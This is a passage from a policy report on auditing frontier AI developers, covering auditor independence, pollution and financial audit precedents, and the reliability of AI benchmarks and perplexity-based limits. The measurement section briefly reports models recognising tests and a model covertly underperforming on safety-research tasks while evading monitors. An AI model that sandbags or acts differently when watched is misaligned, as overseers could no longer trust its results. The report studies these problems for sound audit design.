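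Companies also influence which questions reviewers answer. Partway through METR's work in 2026, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The check is an obvious one for a company that says it puts safety first, and without it, Anthropic's claims about its priorities are harder to test than its claims about speed.

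The finding on speed may also have helped Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his case. It might have appealed to investors too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. This doesn't make METR's estimate wrong, but a company's willingness to open its files on a helpful subject is weak evidence that it would do so on an embarrassing one.

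Reviewers also have reasons to be cautious. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed both facts, and its published criticism suggests that it kept some independence. Readers cannot tell how many criticisms reviewers softened, or how many reviews never began because the parties could not agree on terms.

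A company that volunteers for outside review may end up looking worse than a rival that refuses. Anthropic faced questions in Parliament because METR could report what the company had redacted, whereas a company that never let METR in would have no redactions to explain. Compulsory audits would remove this advantage of refusing.

Mandatory audits would probably go less smoothly than the voluntary reviews have. METR got more access than it expected, and Anthropic's researchers explained what the internal figures meant. A reluctant company could hand over every file the law requires and leave the auditor to work out which ones mattered. The voluntary reviews are good evidence that capable outsiders can find things a company has not published when the company helps them, but much weaker evidence of what they would find at an unwilling company.

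## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois will let each large developer choose and pay its own auditor, and the White House accord leaves both to the companies. Most audit markets work this way. Auditors then earn their living from the organisations they are supposed to judge, which is known as the auditee-pays problem.

Suppose Larkfield pays an audit firm $1 million a year and is likely to keep it for five years. In the first year, the lead auditor finds a serious weakness. A blunt report could cost her firm $4 million in future fees, and other developers may hear that she is difficult. This gives her a reason to soften the report even if Larkfield never threatens her. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings does not remove this incentive, because Larkfield can still reward leniency by renewing the contract.

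Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. A clean report means little if the auditor clears everybody, so auditors should want to be known as strict. The best test of whether reputation is enough comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to hire certified private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that people now propose for AI. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certificate. Yet plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, which was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so auditors probably didn't take all of them.

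Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put a random 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
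- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that plants under the old rules reported paying.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

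Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new rules cut false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from a more honest group of auditors.

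Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives this as 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was slightly over.

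Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the incentive helped, although that comparison was not part of the randomised design. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

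Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to plants across the state in 2015. Software makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence them, and plants now pay a fixed price. The evidence on accuracy covers only the two-year trial. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

### What would carry over to AI companies

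The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord each needed a $1 million audit every year, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work. The total would be $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per company. Even a company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would pay about 0.24 percent of it.

Random assignment would work less well with few auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were active in Gujarat. If only four firms could audit a frontier developer, Larkfield could keep all four friendly with consulting contracts. An auditor also needs months to understand such a company, so a new draw every year would waste much of what the last auditor learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients. A four-year assignment that Larkfield could not end early would keep most of the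 benefit of random assignment, because the auditor would not fear being dropped.

A second team could check an auditor's tests of a model by rerunning a random sample of them on the company's own servers, if the company had kept the exact version the auditor examined. But each additional team with deep access adds a security risk.

The bonus for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare one number with another, but no instrument can measure whether Larkfield's head of safety could really stop a release. One partial solution is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it, an idea that Duflo and colleagues trace to a theoretical paper by David Rahman. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a similar test, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it.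 Three succeeded. Such exercises measure an auditor's technical skill, but not whether the auditor would report an embarrassing fault to a paying client.

### Enron's auditor and the watchdog that followed

Auditing frontier AI is more like financial auditing than pollution auditing, because in financial auditing a few large firms audit complicated clients and read their confidential records. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should do more to keep auditors honest in such a concentrated market, but they doubt that it is enough.

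Enron, an American energy company, used partnerships to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Early in 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop this risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the work. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

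The market therefore punished Andersen for a bad audit, but the prospect of punishment had not made its partners strict. They could count on Enron's fees every year, while the damage to the firm's reputation was uncertain and would fall on all its partners.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients. It also had independent members of the client's board, rather than its managers, choose the auditor, though companies still pay their own auditors. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt that requirement.

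Several studies suggest that PCAOB inspections improved audits anyway. The board began overseeing different companies' audits at different times, and *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used these differences to isolate the effect of oversight. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once oversight had begun, presumably because they trusted the figures more. This measures investors' trust rather than the accuracy of the figures. Two of the researchers also had ties to the board, Leuz as an economic adviser and Gipper as a research fellow, according to Leuz's *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of the study.

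DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after PCAOB inspectors had criticised their work on such controls. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares foreign auditors whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them with those whose governments did not, and finds that the auditors open to inspection did better work.

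The studies all find that outside inspection can improve audits even when the client pays the auditor, but they don't show that it solves the problem. Two decades after Enron, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits they examined at the four biggest firms. A deficiency here means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the client's accounts may still have been correct.

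### When the watchdog comes under pressure

The deficiency rate at the four biggest firms fell from 26 percent in the 2023 inspections to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, according to Ho and Flook (2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in a single year. Either the firms improved remarkably or the board became less strict.

A plan to fold the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) into the SEC passed the House of Representatives in 2025 but failed in the Senate. The board's chair was forced out that July. In early 2026 the SEC replaced four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The new chair had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019, CPA Practice Advisor reports. The board's 2026 budget was cut by 9.4 percent, according to Thomson Reuters. In June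 the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates the odds that chance alone produced the overall improvement in the latest inspection results at about 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14 and 17 percent. The four reports were also dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The article suggests that the PCAOB board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the staff had proposed, but it describes this as speculation. Alternatively, the firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have picked easier audits.

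Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps draft reports and the firms' challenges to them secret. A watchdog for AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing how many of its inspectors' findings it dropped or softened, and why.

Some accountants blame the earlier regime instead. In *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Allison Henry of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants complains of rigid standards and inspections that focus on minor faults. She adds that the number of American firms registered with the board fell by about a quarter between 2021 and the end of 2025. Her institute represents the people the board regulates, but she and the board's defenders agree that the board's priorities change too much with each administration.

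### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that already require AI audits. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor mainly does simple arithmetic. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law only requires the employer to publish the ratio, and no result counts as a failure.

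For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A visitor to a website with no audit can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law. Employers also had a reason not to publish, because a ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue, while a first violation of the law costs at most $500.

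The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. In December 2025, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, operators misdirected three quarters of their calls about the hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

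There are too few reports under Local Law 144 to show much about whether auditors favour the employers who pay them. The law is better evidence that a mandate fails when companies decide whether it covers them and nobody checks. Coverage should be less of a problem for frontier AI laws, because officials can probably name every company that meets the thresholds. But those officials could still repeat the city's mistake of waiting for complaints.

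### Different ways to choose, pay and check auditors

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No designated body |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer or its software supplier | Usually whichever of them hired the auditor | No designated body |
| US financial audits | Independent members of the client's board | The client | The PCAOB |
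| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Independent engineers |
| California's SB 813 (not enacted) | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The attorney general |
| Government examiners | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Legislators and official watchdogs |

Brundage and colleagues think companies should stop paying their auditors directly, and wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. They list several options, including payment by insurers, business customers or an industry levy, but do not recommend one because the evidence is limited. The Gujarat trial is among the few studies they can cite.

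A levy is the most practical of these. The PCAOB already collects $306 million a year from public companies and brokers to fund its work, and a levy for AI audits would be tiny by comparison. But somebody has to set the auditors' fees, and independence from the client does little good if the fees are too low to attract competent firms. In England, most local councils let a central body appoint their auditors and set the fees. By the early 2020s the fees were too low and there were too few auditors, and only about 1 percent of the 2022–23 audits were finished on time.

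Insurers are attractive candidates to pay for audits because they want an accurate picture of the risks they cover. But an insurer that has capped its payout at $500 million has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and the state laws are meant to prevent the largest disasters.

Changing who pays auditors still leaves them dependent on the company for access. METR reviewed Anthropic without pay in 2026 but relied on the company's goodwill for future access. Auditors need a legal right to company files as well as a neutral source of income.

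If officials assign the auditors, a developer can't choose a lenient one, but a government could assign the harshest firm to a company it dislikes. A public lottery among qualified firms would make that harder. A developer should be able to object to a firm that also works for its main competitor, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the objection is fair.

### Limits on jobs, shares and fees

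An auditor who hopes to work for a client may be lenient with it, and one who has just left the client may be judging former colleagues or their own work. Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between auditor and client. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit during the previous year.

Brundage and colleagues want such waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and AI companies, but in frontier AI these periods would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people. An engineer who recently left Larkfield knows where the company keeps its logs and which tests the staff distrust. The paper suggests letting former employees advise on narrow technical questions while somebody else leads the audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company. Everybody else on the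 team should disclose theirs, since many AI specialists hold shares in private companies that they can't easily sell.

Financial auditors also face limits on how much of their income one client may provide, often 10 or 15 percent. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to comply, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 percent, and only six companies signed the accord. A large accounting firm would meet the limit easily, so the limit could push the work towards firms that know less about AI.

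Cooling-off periods have little effect on loyalties that outlast them. The PCAOB's new chair had left Ernst & Young more than six years earlier, so any normal cooling-off period would already have ended. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether officials from the big firms recused themselves from inspections of their former employers.

### A watchdog for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with power to accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. The nonprofit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated readings. If competent teams often reached different conclusions, it would learn that the standards were too vague, even if neither team had been dishonest.

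The paper proposes drawing many board members from outside both AI and auditing to guard against capture by industry. It also proposes several sources of funding, and would let several governments appoint and remove board members, so that the board is harder for one government to capture. The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest that protection against a single government is wise, since the SEC could replace nearly the whole board and cut its budget within weeks. But governments that disagree about AI might also disagree about whom to appoint, and the US government may not want foreign officials helping to oversee audits of American companies.

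Even a well-designed oversight body can leak confidential information. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen PCAOB information. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm helped it learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine, and staff revised the paperwork for those audits. An oversight body for AI auditors would have to protect similar lists, along with some of the developers' secrets.

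### Licensed private verifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private bodies. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete for customers, which would give them a reason to invent cheaper and better methods than a government department could.

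Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure results and withdraw the licences of regulators that fall short. That is plausible for frequent harms such as fraud, but much less so for catastrophes. A lax regulator and a strict one could both go ten years without a disaster, leaving the government no figures to tell them apart.

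California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. The bill did not become law, but legislators in other states have since proposed similar schemes, usually under the name "independent verification organisations".

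Legal protection could attract developers that would never otherwise volunteer for an audit. It also makes a bad certificate more harmful, since a victim might lose a lawsuit because a verifier chosen and paid by the developer was careless. Legislators who offer this protection should limit it to the risks the verifier examined and withdraw it if the developer misled the verifier. They would also have more reason than usual to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers.

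### Government examiners

Government examiners avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor, because they don't need the company's business. They can also hold classified information about weapons that a private auditor may never see. Government examiners already inspect banks.

Government examiners have problems of their own. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had been slow to grasp the bank's weaknesses and had not pressed it hard enough to fix those they had identified. Governments also pay their staff much less than AI companies do. The American government has a stake in the findings, because it buys AI from the companies it would be examining and wants them to stay ahead of China's. A new administration could tell examiners to be lenient with the whole industry or harsh with one firm.

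Using both private and government examiners seems safer than relying on either alone. Private auditors could do most of the auditing, under multi-year assignments that the companies don't control, while government specialists test for weapons risks and a watchdog repeats a sample of the audits. Political pressure on one of these groups would then do less damage to the others.

### Whether there are enough auditors

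Frontier AI has very few outside examiners. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The AI Evaluator Forum, which testing organisations set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards, had eight founding members, all in the United States or Britain. One was AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage works for, which promotes frontier AI auditing and so has an interest in its growth.

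Accounting firms could add people quickly, though they would still need AI specialists to work with them. Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times in 2025 that they were preparing to offer assurance on AI. Brundage and colleagues also hope to train academic researchers, including graduate students who would welcome the income. They worry that small auditors will avoid the riskiest companies for fear of lawsuits, and suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow good practice.

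The shortage may be less severe than it sounds, because few companies need an audit. METR's review of research speed at Anthropic took about half a person-year and covered one question. If a moderate-assurance audit of a whole company took twenty times as much work, six audits would need about 60 people for a year, or a fifth of a workforce of 300. That is feasible, but those people would have less time to test new models before release. Brundage and colleagues think existing talent could probably cover the lower assurance levels but not the highest.

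People who want to delay a mandate fear that companies would have to hire whoever was available, and that hurried auditors would produce box-ticking reports. Supporters of an early mandate reply that no firm will train fifty specialists for customers who may never come. Gujarat's experience gives some support to both sides. Its 1996 mandate created dozens of audit firms, but for years much of what they reported was false. The auditors reported more honestly only when the rules rewarded them for it.

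A mandate with a fixed start date and modest initial requirements therefore seems better than waiting for the profession to mature, provided that legislators settle who will choose, pay and check the auditors before the mandate takes effect. Illinois has until 2028 to do so. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and after that the companies and auditors will have business relationships to protect.

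## Measuring AI systems well enough to report on and audit them

Auditors and readers of transparency reports will rely heavily on test scores, but a score alone is not enough to estimate risk. Larkfield's model got 54 percent of 150 biology questions right. To estimate the danger, someone would also need to know whether those were the right questions, how much the model adds to what a person could find online, how often its safeguards would stop someone from misusing it, and how many people would try.

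### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for the claims people base on them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. They judge it a generally valid test of school maths, but think that treating a high score as a sign of general logical reasoning needs more explanation. Models also do much worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into their training data.

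The same team had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimated the uncertainty in their results. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. The review left out in-house tests that companies never submit to a conference, which might be better, although outsiders have little way of knowing.

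Some tests seem to measure something different from what their names suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about which of two gym partners, Maria or John, is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings for accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure companies publish with a new model, so a company could report progress on bias by building a model that reasons better.

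Desai and colleagues also compared tests labeled as measuring the same concept. Different reasoning tests ranked the models in fairly similar orders, but different tests of refusal, bias or safety detection often barely agreed. The scoring method sometimes mattered more than the subject. Tests that used another AI model as the judge resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did.

A word like "bias" covers several different things, so this doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. But if two developers each publish a good "refusal" score from different tests, a reader can't compare the scores. A good refusal score can also hide a fault, since models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

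Even a valid test becomes less useful once models get nearly everything right. About 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, long a standard test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so even a model that always answered correctly would not score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. A developer that tied a safety threshold to such a test would have to replace the test every few years.

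### How far chance could move a score

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. Desai and colleagues checked some of their results against HELM, a large earlier study. On ten benchmarks the two studies' rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). On four others the average correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM had shown the models a few worked examples first and the new study had not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies, but a change of format seems to have been enough to change the models' rankings.

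Uncertainty is the range of true values that could reasonably have produced a result. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tries at a task. If the tries are independent, the standard error, which indicates how far chance typically moves the result, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

The true pass rate probably lies within about two standard errors of the result, or between 72 and 88 percent. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 85 percent, this test can't show whether the model has reached that threshold. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tries, so 400 tries with the same pass rate would narrow the range to between 76 and 84 percent.

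By the same calculation, Larkfield's 54 percent on 150 questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46 to 62 percent, so the company could not be confident that the model was below its 60 percent threshold. A framework could require the safeguards whenever the top of the range is above the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to run longer tests, because they narrow the range.

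A safeguard can pass every test and still fail often in wide use. Suppose it stops all of 300 independent attacks. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so testers can't confidently rule out a rate near 1 percent. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Attackers can also keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

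These calculations treat every question as separate evidence, but test questions are often related. Suppose the 100 tries were five questions about each of 20 laboratory procedures. A model that understands a procedure will tend to get all five right. If answers about the same procedure have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The 100 questions give about as much information as 33 independent ones, so the standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.07 and the range widens to between 66 and 94 percent. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error on some popular tests.

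Companies could report such uncertainty ranges with almost no extra work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a range for each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, such as 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0. Under the American state laws, large developers must summarise their risk assessments but don't have to report the uncertainty in them.

### How hard the testers tried

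Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, for example with better instructions, extra tools, more attempts or further training. It can change a score substantially. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and reports elsewhere that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each truthfully advertise the higher score, depending on which GPT-6.2 Astra result they used.

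A customer comparing products should probably prefer the standard setup, because it tests every model the same way. An auditor concerned with misuse should look at the higher score, provided that it reflects the model's work rather than the setup's. A low score after little effort by the testers is almost no evidence of how dangerous a model is, since users will spend months finding better ways to use it after its release. A useful report would state how long the testers had, which tools they gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

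### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research examined an early version of the model in February 2026 but gave no formal assessment, because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments.

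OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers presented a coding task as safety research, but about 16 percent when they presented matched tasks as capabilities research. The model did not mention that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The company linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. An auditor could get a misleadingly low score in the same way, although the model was responding to the purpose of the work rather than to being tested.

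Auditors therefore have another reason to trust an alarming result more than a reassuring one. A model that breaks into a server during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may be either incapable or unwilling. Auditors can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real use, by briefly training the model on a task to see if its score jumps, and by checking its reasoning and internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test.

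### Tests on real work and real people

Researchers can check a benchmark by testing whether it predicts performance on real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index, so a customer who had seen only the index would have expected a tie, but Astra averaged 65 percent in the grading, 17 points below Fable. Another employer with different tasks might have ranked them the other way round.

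The most direct test of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology is to give it to some people and not to others. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each person to an internet group or to a group with access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

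About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, too few to rule out a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have cut the chance by a quarter or more than doubled it.

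This trial came much closer to measuring real help than any set of written questions could. But it was slow, and when its results appeared in February 2026, the models it used were more than six months old. Much stronger ones have appeared since. Regulators could not reasonably demand such a trial for every release, but an occasional one could show which cheap tests predict real help, and auditors could then rely more on those.

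### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure that all developers could use, and on other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader call for agreed limits eight days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

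Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. The model goes through a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in an even choice among four tokens.

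Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, about 1.39 in this case, and call it the loss. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a much later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model.

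Small differences in pretraining loss may correspond to large differences in ability. Pachocki associates the model with a loss of 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that pace, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

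Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December by publishing the company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his reasoning and figures.

Kaplan first objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write software. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

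| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

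In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved over time at 52 percent of the pace of the best such models (range 35 to 75 percent). It is far from certain that this applies to the leading companies, but if it did, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

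Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the figure. A developer could change its training so that perplexity got worse but the model did not, and this would cost almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the company's training code and data.

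Honest companies could also get different figures because they divide text into tokens differently. If a second model also gave the passage above a probability of 1/256 but split it into eight tokens instead of four, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a single dataset for all companies to use.

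The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Companies could also develop better training methods while the limit was in place, then improve their models very quickly once it rose. Larsen and colleagues share this last worry but still think a limit would do more good than harm.

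*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets nine right. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on eight questions and 0.4 on two, so it gets eight right. The second model is less accurate but has the lower perplexity, about 1.3 compared with 1.7, because perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives the correct answers as well as how many it gets right.

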